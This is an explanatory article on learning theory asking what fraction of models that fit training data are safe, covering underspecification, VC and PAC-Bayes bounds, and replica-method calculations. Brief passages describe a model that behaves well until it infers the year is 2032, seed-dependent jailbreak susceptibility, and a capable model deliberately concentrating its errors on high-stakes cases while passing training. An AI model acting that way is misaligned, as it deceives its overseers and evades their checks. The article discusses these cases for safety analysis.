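# Typical-case and worst-case analysis of learning: what fraction of models that fit the training data are safe?

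## What a fraction of safe models means

Worst-case and typical-case analysis are two ways of working out how a machine-learning system will behave on inputs that were not in its training data. Both start from the fact that many different models can usually fit the same training data and give different answers on other inputs. In worst-case analysis, a statement must hold for every model that fits the data, while in typical-case analysis it must hold for almost all of them, under some stated way of counting. For safety, the typical-case question seems to be what fraction of the models that fit the training data are safe.

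The fraction of safe models is defined only after someone chooses which models count as the same, how much weight each one gets, and what a model must do to count as safe. Different choices give different fractions, even for the same data and the same network.

### Parameters, functions and gaps in the data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Their values determine the function the network computes, which is a rule that assigns an output to each input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this link between parameters and functions the parameter-function map. Many parameter settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Training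 searches for parameters with low training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels in the training data. Generalisation is the network's performance on new inputs, which the training loss does not measure.

Suppose a small controller reads three bits from its sensors and answers 0 (carry on) or 1 (stop). Three bits make eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions from inputs to answers. The training data contain the right answers for six inputs, 000 to 101. A function that fits the data must give those six answers but can give either answer on 110 and 111, so four functions remain. The right answer is 0 on 110, where a mistake causes a needless stop, and 1 on 111, where a mistake causes an accident.

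| Function | Answer on 110 | Answer on 111 | Share of the parameter settings that fit | Chance that training picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 60% | 30% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 15% | 50% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5% | 10% |

The percentages are hypothetical. A and B handle the dangerous input correctly, so half of the functions are safe. They occupy 80 per cent of the parameter settings that fit the data, so the safe fraction is 80 per cent if we count parameter settings instead. A training algorithm that selects functions with the probabilities in the last column would produce a safe controller 40 per cent of the time.

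The solution set is the set of all parameter settings of a given architecture that fit the training data to a stated tolerance. Here the tolerance is zero, so every member is an interpolator, a model with no training error. Adding a label for 111 would remove C and D from the set and resolve the ambiguity in this example. Labeling every missing input is impossible for images or paragraphs of text, because any data set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

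Real training runs leave gaps of this kind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They repeatedly trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of a run. The copies scored similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which probe performance on, for example, a subgroup of people or data from a different instrument. These differences suggest that the data left the choice of rule open, because if the data had favored one wrong rule, every copy should have had the same defect.

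Language models also show this effect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions converged early in training and then diverged. Only the larger models slowly converged again. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the pretraining seed also noticeably changes which harmful prompts get past a model's safety training.

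These gaps matter for AI safety because developers try to make systems safe largely by choosing training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning on chosen examples and learning from human preferences both work this way, so they shape a model's behaviour in new situations only indirectly. It warns that the data may fit a simple, misaligned solution as well as the intended, more complex one. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes the point more generally. It says that training data fix behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain, and that inductive biases decide which of the many matching functions a model learns. Inductive biases are tendencies to learn some functions rather than others, and they come from the optimiser, the architecture and other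 design choices. In the controller example, they determine which of the four candidates is learned. If they nearly always led to A or B, a developer could worry less about the missing label.

### Which models are the same, and how to count them

Two models are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs, to a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs. The choice of inputs alone can determine what fraction of models counts as safe. On the six labelled inputs, all four controllers are equivalent, so this comparison cannot separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with a teacher, the rule that produced the labels, and calls the two equivalent if they agree with probability 1 on inputs from the data distribution. This definition is sensible for studying test error, but if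 111 never occurs under the distribution, it makes A and C equivalent even though one of them causes the accident. A definition of equivalence used to count safe models has to cover the inputs on which safety depends.

Equal training loss is a weaker condition than identical behaviour on the training data. Two classifiers that each get one training example wrong have the same error rate, even if they fail on different examples. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, notes both that models can reach the same loss in different ways and that models that behave identically on the training data can diverge after deployment.

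Counting models also requires a base measure, which is a probability distribution over parameters. Researchers often use the distribution from which they initialise networks. Under the parameter-function map, each function gets the total probability of the parameters that produce it, and these probabilities can be very unequal.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved this for a perceptron without a threshold, one of the simplest networks. It multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. With three bits, the perceptron outputs 0 on every input exactly when none of the three weights is positive. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, that happens with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. So an eighth of the weight settings produce "always 0", which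 is only one of 256 functions, most of which this perceptron cannot compute. The general theorem is that, for *n* input bits, the number of inputs on which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With three bits, the three functions it can compute that output 1 on exactly one input share another eighth, an average of 1/24 each.

The inequality between functions' probabilities grows with the size of the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random parameter settings for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. There are 2¹²⁸ functions on seven bits, and this network can compute almost all of them, but a few simple functions appeared repeatedly. They fitted a curve to the frequencies and estimated that the probabilities of individual functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation,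 since ten billion draws can show only about ten orders of magnitude directly, but even the observed part shows that the functions are not equally likely.

The meaning of "uniform over parameters" therefore depends on how the model is written down. Buzaglo and colleagues give an example in which the parameters are a string of bits. The bits up to a stop marker describe a function, and the rest are ignored. In a ten-bit string, a function with a three-bit description (marker included) leaves seven bits free, so at least 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 strings produce it. A function that needs all ten bits may be produced by only one string. If the parameters are instead only the valid descriptions, and no function has two descriptions, then a uniform choice of parameters makes all functions equally likely. Both versions contain the same functions, but the fraction of parameter settings that produce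 a function with a given property can be very different.

How much the results depend on the base measure is disputable. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) weight linear classifiers uniformly by direction. They expect other reasonable distributions to lead to the same main conclusions, because such distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform one. This means that any set with zero weight under the uniform distribution also has zero weight under the others, but a set with a small weight can still gain a large one. In the controller table, for example, the last column is absolutely continuous with respect to the column before it, yet C rises from 15 to 50 per cent. The experimental evidence is mixed. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw very little change in their overall curve between Gaussian and uniform parameters,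 while Mingard and colleagues found that the shape of the distribution does affect individual functions that output 1 equally often.

### Which test of safety

The last choice is the test for safety, which can change the safe fraction even when the models and the base measure stay the same. If a controller only has to stop on 111, A and B pass and the safe fraction is 80 per cent of parameter settings. If it must be correct on every input, only A passes and the fraction falls to 60 per cent. If it may err on one input in eight, A, B and C all pass and the fraction is 95 per cent.

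The measured fraction of good models also depends on the accuracy required. Theisen and colleagues studied linear classifiers that told shirts from trousers in small images. Of the classifiers that fitted 350 training images perfectly, about 60 per cent were at least 95 per cent accurate on test images, and nearly all were at least 92 per cent accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety where a single failure is intolerable. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant suggesting an action that does large-scale harm. By that standard, a model that behaves catastrophically on even one input is unsafe, however well it does on the rest.

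### Worst case, average case and typical case

A worst-case bound holds for every model in a class that fits the data, or for every data distribution. Every controller in the table answers at least six of the eight inputs correctly, so 25 per cent is a valid worst-case bound on the error rate. No such guarantee is possible for input 111, because C and D fit the data and fail there. An average-case statement gives a mean. If the eight inputs are equally likely, A makes no errors, B and C err on one input in eight, and D errs on two. Weighted by parameter share, the mean error is 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.15 × 1/8 + 0.05 × 2/8, or about 5.6 per cent.

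A typical-case statement describes nearly all of the solution set. Here, all but 5 per cent of the parameter settings err on at most one input in eight. In the strict sense, a typical solution has the properties that nearly all solutions share, where the fraction of exceptions under the base measure shrinks towards zero as the system grows. Four functions are too few to show this, but Theisen and colleagues found that the errors of interpolating classifiers clustered more tightly around a single value as the dimension rose, in artificial data with up to 1,000 dimensions.

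Theisen and colleagues also showed how much the typical and worst cases can differ. The task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, again with 350 training images. Of 10,000 linear classifiers sampled from the solution set, nearly all reached 95 per cent accuracy on test images. They then added deliberately misleading training points and fitted classifiers to the enlarged set. These classifiers still got all the original training images right, so they belonged to the original solution set, but their test accuracy was close to zero. A typical-case result can neglect such classifiers, which a worst-case bound has to allow for. In the controller example, this neglect may be dangerous, because the 95 per cent with at most one error include C, whose one error is the accident.

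A worst-case analysis can also consider every possible rule for labelling the data. If the right answers on 110 and 111 could be anything, each of the four functions is wrong on both under some rule. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) contrasts bounds of this kind, which hold for any labelling rule, with the error of a typical solution when one fixed teacher supplies the labels. Typical-case work usually averages over training sets as well. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) contrasts this with the usual practice in computer science of judging a class of problems by its hardest instance. "Typical" can therefore refer to the data, the model, or both.

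A Gibbs learner is an idealised learner that draws its model at random from the solution set according to the base measure, so its probability of returning a safe model is the fraction of safe models. One can build it by drawing parameters from the base measure repeatedly until a setting fits the training data. For the controller, this procedure returns A 60 per cent of the time and a safe function 80 per cent of the time.

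Practical training instead usually starts from random parameters and improves them step by step with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which may reach some parts of the solution set more easily than others. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives this possible bias as its reason for using guess and check in its experiments. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) uses separate symbols for the probability that SGD finds a function and the probability that random sampling finds it. How close these probabilities are is an empirical question, and the claim that they roughly agree is part of the volume hypothesis.

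### A fraction of models and a fraction of inputs

"This system is 99 per cent safe" could mean that 99 per cent of the models that fit the data are safe, or that one particular model behaves safely on 99 per cent of inputs. The first figure depends on a base measure over parameters, the second on a distribution over inputs. In the controller example, 20 per cent of the parameter settings fail on 111. A finished controller that computes A always stops on 111 and one that computes C never does, so neither fails there 20 per cent of the time. C's overall failure rate depends on how often 111 occurs. It is one in eight if all inputs are equally common and one in a million if 111 is that rare, but the share of parameter settings that fail on 111 is 20 per cent in both cases.

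Theorems about random interpolators contain both quantities. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that, given enough training data, the probability that a randomly drawn interpolator errs on a fraction ε or more of inputs is below δ. Here δ bounds a fraction of models, and ε is a fraction of inputs. A smaller δ makes models with error rates of at least ε rarer, but a model with an error rate well below ε can still fail on exactly the inputs that matter.

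Small failure rates add up over many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the probability that a given query produces a harmful output from one model. If the probabilities for *n* queries are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With a probability of one in a million on each query, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, while a million queries in deployment have about a 63 per cent chance of producing a harmful output. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method needs the trained model and a source of realistic queries,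 but no base measure.

Such a forecast assumes that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that infers the current year from its input and behaves as its developers want until that year is 2032, so its failure rate on inputs that point to earlier years is zero. An adversary can also break the assumption by searching for rare inputs that cause failures and sending them on purpose. UK AISI therefore holds that arguments from average-case behaviour do not give high assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

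## Worst-case bounds and what they leave out

The simplest worst-case bound on generalisation needs only a finite class of models and training examples drawn independently from one distribution.

### Counting the models in a finite class

Let H be a class of |H| models, fixed before seeing the data, and let the training data be *n* random examples. Call a model bad if its error rate on the distribution is at least ε. A bad model gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all *n* right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−εn).

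That covers one bad model, and the class may contain up to |H| of them. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So the chance that any bad model fits all the data is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in H has an error rate below this ε.

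Suppose each model takes a million bits to describe. The class then has 2^1,000,000 members, and ln |H| is about 693,000. With ten million examples and δ = 0.01, ε is (693,147 + 4.6)/10,000,000, or about 7 per cent. Demanding much more confidence barely changes the bound, since a δ of one in a billion would only raise the 4.6 to 20.7, but doubling the number of bits doubles the bound.

Here δ is a probability over training sets, not a fraction of models. There is a small chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails, but otherwise it holds for every model that fits the data. The bound may still be far above the true worst-case error, because the union bound adds up each bad model's chance of fitting the data as if no two bad models could fit the same data. For some simple students, physicists can calculate the worst-case error directly with the replica method.

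### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the parameters are real numbers, the class is infinite and the bound above is useless. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different ways a class can label a finite set of points, instead of counting models. Their method is a form of uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap between training error and true error for all models in a class at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) calls it the earliest and most popular mathematical tool for proving generalisation.

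The VC dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that output 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 otherwise can give a single point either label, but they can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many cutoffs. Linear classifiers with *k* weights and a threshold have a VC dimension of *k* + 1.

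A class with VC dimension *d* can label *n* points in at most (en/d)^d ways, if *n* is at least *d*. This number grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the labellings of 2*n* points matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator then has an error rate of at most

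(2/n) × (d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

For linear classifiers of images with 784 pixels, *d* is 785, and a million examples give a bound of about 2 per cent. With only 785 examples, the bound is more than 100 per cent, which makes it vacuous, meaning it is true but rules nothing out.

### Why these bounds failed for large networks

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and their VC dimension is usually too high for a useful bound. A useful bound might still exist if training used only a small, simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much the networks could fit in practice. They replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with random ones. Stochastic gradient descent fitted the random labels perfectly, with the same settings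 as for the true labels. As the share of random labels approached one, the error on new pictures approached 90 per cent, the error rate of guessing among ten categories.

This result shows that no bound that depends only on the class, the number of examples and the training error can explain why the networks generalised well on the true labels. All three are the same for the true labels and the random ones, so the bound is the same too. It must be at least 90 per cent to be correct for the random labels, so it is at least 90 per cent for the true labels as well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the effective class were simple, the networks would have had high training error on the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that regularisation, which discourages complex solutions, could improve generalisation but was not necessary for it.

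A possible remedy was to apply uniform convergence only to the models that training returns. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed examples in which even this fails. They considered only classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all with test error below some small ε. Two-sided uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error in both directions, still gave no guarantee better than 1 − ε.

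A set of good classifiers can produce such a bad bound because the bound must hold for every pairing of a classifier in the set with a typical data set, including data sets on which that classifier was not trained. In the linear example, each input has an informative part and a noisy part. Reversing the noise in a training set gives a second, equally likely data set. The classifier trained on the first data set gets every example in the second wrong, although it is almost always right on fresh inputs, so the gap between its error on the second data set and its test error is close to 1.

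That gap is harmless because the error on the sample is higher than the test error, so the argument does not refute every one-sided bound. Nagarajan (2021) adds in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. But the examples show that restricting the class to well-behaved models is not always enough.

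### PAC-Bayes bounds

The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the models. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") can give some models larger shares than others, using a probability distribution P over models chosen before seeing the data. This literature calls the base measure P a prior.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove their bound with a weighted version of the union bound. Model *h* gets the share δP(h), and all the shares together add up to at most δ. For one fixed model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by *t* or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for *t* gives a bound for all models at once:

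true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If P is uniform, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln |H|. The million-bit example then gives a gap of about 19 percentage points instead of 7, because this version also covers models that make training errors. If P assigns higher probability to simple models, a simple model has a small penalty even when the class is enormous.

The general form also covers a learner that draws its model at random from a distribution Q. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that are rare under P.

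For a Gibbs learner, Q is P restricted to the solution set, and the divergence is exactly ln(1/P(solution set)). If one in a billion random parameter settings fits all 2,000 training examples, the divergence is 20.7. The sharper PAC-Bayes formula in Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, then limits the average error over the solution set to about 1.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Individual solutions can be much worse than this average.

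A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for any base measure P chosen without looking at the training data, even one unrelated to how training works. A poor choice of P only weakens the bound, whereas a fraction of safe models depends on using the right base measure.

### Bounds for language models

For language models, researchers usually choose a P under which a model that compresses to L bits has probability about 2^(−L). The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69L, so the bound is useful only if the model compresses to few bits compared with the amount of data.

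*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the error of the open Pythia language models in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Because neighbouring tokens are not independent, the paper uses a theorem for dependent sequences, which bounds the expected loss on each token given the actual text before it. An illustrative calculation in the paper assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter after compression and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens. The bound is about 1.8 nats higher, equivalent to guessing among about 45. Guessing at random from the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 11 nats.

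In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) compressed models much further by recording how to recreate them. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, and a teacher model selects the ones on which the student trains. Anyone with the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student, and the list took about one bit per parameter. In the calculation above, using one bit instead of three would reduce the gap from 1.8 to roughly 0.7 nats. The bound also became tighter as the models grew, because the number of bits per parameter fell. However, it applies to the student, not to a model trained in the usual way.

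A non-vacuous bound can still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by its internal features instead of its parameters. The resulting bound guarantees that GPT-2 Small has a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

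Fine-tuning allows tighter bounds because only the change to the model needs to be described. The original model can be part of P if its developers did not use the same examples to build it. Zhu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, then transferred the result to a student model with a very small update. The student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy.

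The most direct application to safety is by Lamb and colleagues, who fine-tuned judges, models that decide whether another model's response is safe, and compared ways of making the update smaller. Standard LoRA trains a pair of small matrices for each layer it adapts. LoRA-XS trains fewer numbers, and their own method, LoRA-GT, can encode the whole update in as few as 80 bits plus a small overhead. The table shows their results for Qwen3Guard, an eight-billion-parameter judge, on two collections of labelled responses. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence.

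| Update method | BeaverTails (300,567 examples): test error | BeaverTails: guaranteed maximum | Egida (792 examples): test error | Egida: guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 14.1% | 100% | 9.7% | 100% |
| LoRA-XS | 16.8% | 22.5% | 14.3% | 99.6% |
| LoRA-GT | 16.2% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 36.0% |

LoRA has the lowest test error but no useful guarantee. On BeaverTails, its updates took at least 800,000 bits. Even with no training errors, the finite-class formula would give an error bound of 0.69 × 800,000/300,567, or more than 180 per cent. LoRA may still generalise well, but this bound cannot show it.

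### What the bounds promise for safety

These results limit the average error on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies if someone changes the monitored model, its system prompt or the kind of requests it receives. Zhu and colleagues can bound performance on a new distribution, but only with labelled examples from it that were not used to choose the model. This is an ordinary held-out test, which needs no penalty for the size of the model class because it tests one finished model. The bounds for pretraining cover only how well a model predicts the next token in existing text, not the quality or safety of what it writes.

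Failures rarer than ε can remain even on the training distribution. In the million-bit example, the 7 per cent bound cannot exclude a model that fails on one input in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 693 billion examples. Even the three-bit controller, with only 256 possible functions, can require many examples. Suppose the dangerous input 111 occurs once in a million inputs, and function C fails only on that input. To exclude C with 95 per cent confidence, the finite-class bound requires about 8.5 million random examples.

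An average error rate also does not show which inputs the model gets wrong. If high-stakes inputs make up a fraction *q* of the distribution, a model with an error rate of ε can fail on a fraction ε/q of them, or on all of them if *q* is no larger than ε. Suppose a judge with a guaranteed error rate of at most 16.9 per cent checks 10,000 responses, of which 100 would cause serious harm. If it errs at the maximum rate regardless of the stakes, it misses about 17 of the 100. But it could also miss all 100, and if it judged every other response correctly, its overall error rate would be 1 per cent, well within the guarantee.

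A capable model might produce this second pattern on purpose. UK AISI raises this problem with its own plan to prove that a training method leads to honest systems, given enough data, computing power and other resources. Such proofs would usually guarantee success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, but an advanced model could control where they occur. To do this, it would have to recognise the high-stakes cases and behave well on the training examples. The bounds don't rule out such a model, because its average error can be very low.

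Developers could draw the labelled examples from high-stakes situations, so that ε limits the error rate there. Egida, for example, contains adversarial prompts, but the best guarantee for Qwen3Guard in the table is still 36 per cent. Developers also may not be able to produce the situations that matter most. UK AISI also asks whether it is possible to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases. One suggestion is to average over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect. This would limit the damage from an error but would not make errors rarer.

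### The case for worst-case guarantees

Despite these gaps, worst-case bounds have an important advantage for safety because they require no assumption about how training selects among solutions. The finite-class bound holds for gradient descent, for a Gibbs learner, and even for an adversary who studies the training data and chooses the worst interpolator in the class. Zhu and colleagues use this freedom in a setup where the teacher and student start from the same original model. The teacher's update can be large because the bound counts only the description of the student's much smaller update.

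A worst-case bound holds whichever solution training produces, but a typical-case estimate can be wrong if training favours some solutions more than the estimate assumes. In the controller example, function C occupied 15 per cent of the parameter settings that fitted the data, but training produced it half the time. An estimate based on parameter settings would therefore understate how often training produces C. If "safe" means an error rate below ε on the training distribution, a successful worst-case bound makes the safe fraction of the solution set 100 per cent under every base measure.

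A worst-case bound must cover solutions that training may almost never find, so it can be much weaker than a statement about typical solutions. For example, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that the error of a randomly chosen interpolator depends on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, rather than on the VC dimension of the full class. Such theorems give the number of examples a random interpolator needs, but they apply to a trained network only if training selects solutions in a similar way.

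## Computing the typical solution with the replica method

In a few simple models, physicists can calculate the error rate of a typical solution instead of bounding it. Their main tool, the replica method, comes from the study of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact in a random pattern. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner applied it to neural networks, treating the weights as the atoms and the training examples as the random pattern. The method can also give the error rate of the worst solution, so physicists can compare the two directly.

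### The teacher-student perceptron

The standard model is a perceptron with *N* inputs and *N* weights, which outputs the sign (+1 or −1) of the weighted sum of its inputs. A teacher perceptron with random weights labels *n* = α*N* random inputs with independent Gaussian components, so α is the number of training examples per weight. A student perceptron must reproduce these labels. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change its outputs, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Each student is therefore a point on a sphere in *N* dimensions, and the base measure is uniform over that sphere.

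*Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) describes the solution set geometrically. Each example divides the sphere into two halves, and only the students in one half give the right label. The solution set is the intersection of the correct halves. It is convex, meaning that the shortest path between two solutions contains only solutions. Gardner's volume, V, is the fraction of the sphere that this region covers, which equals the probability that a random student fits all the data. A Gibbs learner picks a random point inside the region.

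The overlap R between a student and the teacher is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The two disagree on an input when it falls between their decision boundaries. Since the inputs have no preferred direction, the probability of this is the angle divided by π, so the student's error rate is

ε = arccos(R)/π.

A student with an overlap of 0 is wrong on half of inputs, and one with an overlap of 0.99 is wrong on about 4.5 per cent.

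### A first estimate: the annealed average

Most points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so students close to the teacher are extremely rare. The share of students at overlap R is roughly (1 − R²)^(N/2). But a student with error rate ε fits all the data with probability (1 − ε)^(αN), which favours students close to the teacher. The average volume of solutions at each overlap is the product of these two factors.

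Since R = cos(πε), the term 1 − R² equals sin²(πε). The logarithm of the product, divided by *N*, is therefore

ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε).

Setting its derivative to zero gives π cot(πε) = α/(1 − ε). When ε is small, the left side is about 1/ε and the right side about α, so the maximum is at

ε ≈ 1/α.

With 20 examples per weight, this approximation gives an error rate of 5 per cent, and solving the equation exactly gives 4.7 per cent.

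The maximum is very sharp. With 100 weights and 2,000 examples, there are about 10³² times as many students with an error rate of 10 per cent as with 4.7 per cent, but each is about 10⁴⁹ times less likely to fit the data. The average volume of solutions is therefore smaller at 10 per cent error than at 4.7 per cent, by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Doubling the number of weights and examples would square this factor, so in a large network nearly all of the volume is at almost the same error rate.

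### Why the average volume misleads

This calculation averages V over all possible datasets, giving what physicists call an annealed average. The average can be far from the volume for a typical dataset, because V is a product of many random factors. Suppose that each example multiplies the volume by either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. After 100 examples, the average volume is 0.5¹⁰⁰. But a typical dataset contains about 50 factors of each kind, so its volume is about (0.9 × 0.1)⁵⁰ = 0.3¹⁰⁰, which is smaller than the average by a factor of about 10²². A few datasets with unusually many factors of 0.9 account for most of the average.

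Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives a more extreme example from the perceptron. If the labels are random, any student gets each label right with probability 1/2, so the average volume of students that fit n examples is 2⁻ⁿ. But for large networks with more than two examples per weight, almost every dataset has no solution, so the whole average comes from a vanishing fraction of datasets.

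The remedy is to average ln V, which physicists call a quenched average. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many comparable terms is usually close to its mean. In large networks, (ln V)/*N* is therefore almost the same for every dataset, a property called self-averaging. Datasets with an unusually large volume constrain the student weakly and allow more poor solutions. The annealed average gives these datasets too much weight, so its error estimate of 1/α is too high.

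### The replica trick

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica trick replaces it with averages of powers of V. For small *m*, Vᵐ is approximately 1 + *m* ln V, so

average of ln V = limit, as *m* approaches 0, of (average of Vᵐ − 1)/*m*.

If *m* is a whole number, Vᵐ is the probability that *m* students, drawn independently from the base measure, all fit the same dataset. These students are the replicas. With one replica, the calculation is the annealed one above.

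With two replicas, the overlap between the students matters. Suppose each student disagrees with the teacher on 5 per cent of inputs. When the teacher and the two students do not all give the same answer, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the probability that both students are right is 1 minus half the sum of the three disagreement rates. If the students also disagree with each other on 5 per cent of inputs, this probability is 92.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would be only 90.25 per cent. Similar students tend to fit, or fail to fit, the same examples, and the annealed calculation misses this correlation.

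For *m* replicas, the average depends on each student's overlap with the teacher and on the overlap between each pair of students. The examples are independent, so the probability that the students fit all of them is the probability that they fit one, raised to the power α*N*. The share of student groups with a given set of overlaps is also exponential in *N*. As in the annealed calculation, one set of overlaps therefore dominates the average when *N* is large, and we need to find that set.

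The usual guess, called replica symmetry, is that each replica has the same overlap *R* with the teacher and each pair of replicas has the same overlap *q*, since the replicas are interchangeable. This reduces the problem to two numbers and produces a formula in which *m* no longer has to be whole. The last step is to let *m* approach 0. This step is not rigorous, because a function's values at 1, 2, 3 and so on do not determine its values near 0. Replica symmetry can also be false. If the solution set consists of separate clusters, for example, two random solutions may be close together or far apart, and a single *q* cannot describe both cases.

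Lucibello and Malatesta show that the replica-symmetric formula can give the wrong limit on what a perceptron with weights of +1 or −1 can fit. With random labels, the distance between two typical solutions in the formula shrinks to zero at α = 1.27. If this were the limit, each one-bit weight would store 1.27 bits, which is impossible. The correct limit is α = 0.833, where the logarithm of the number of solutions becomes negative and beyond which the formula no longer describes real solutions.

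### Learning curves for typical solutions

In the teacher-student model, replica symmetry holds and the answer is even simpler, because the overlap *q* between two students equals the overlap R between a student and the teacher. The teacher is a random point on the sphere that fits the data, so it is statistically indistinguishable from any other random solution. Two Gibbs students therefore disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with the teacher.

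The equation for the remaining unknown follows from Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*:

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) × average of e^(−Rt²/2)/H(−√R t),

where the average is over a standard normal variable *t*, and H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds *x*. As R approaches 1, the average approaches about 2.26, so √(1 − R) is about 1.39/α. For small angles, ε is about √(2(1 − R))/π, which gives an error rate of about 0.625/α for the Gibbs learner.

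The Bayes-optimal learner does better by letting all solutions vote on each new input, weighted by the base measure. No other method has a lower average error in this model. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives its error rate as arccos(R/√q)/π. When *q* = R, this is arccos(√R)/π, or about 0.442/α, which is smaller than the Gibbs error by a factor of √2. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives the same constant as 0.4417.

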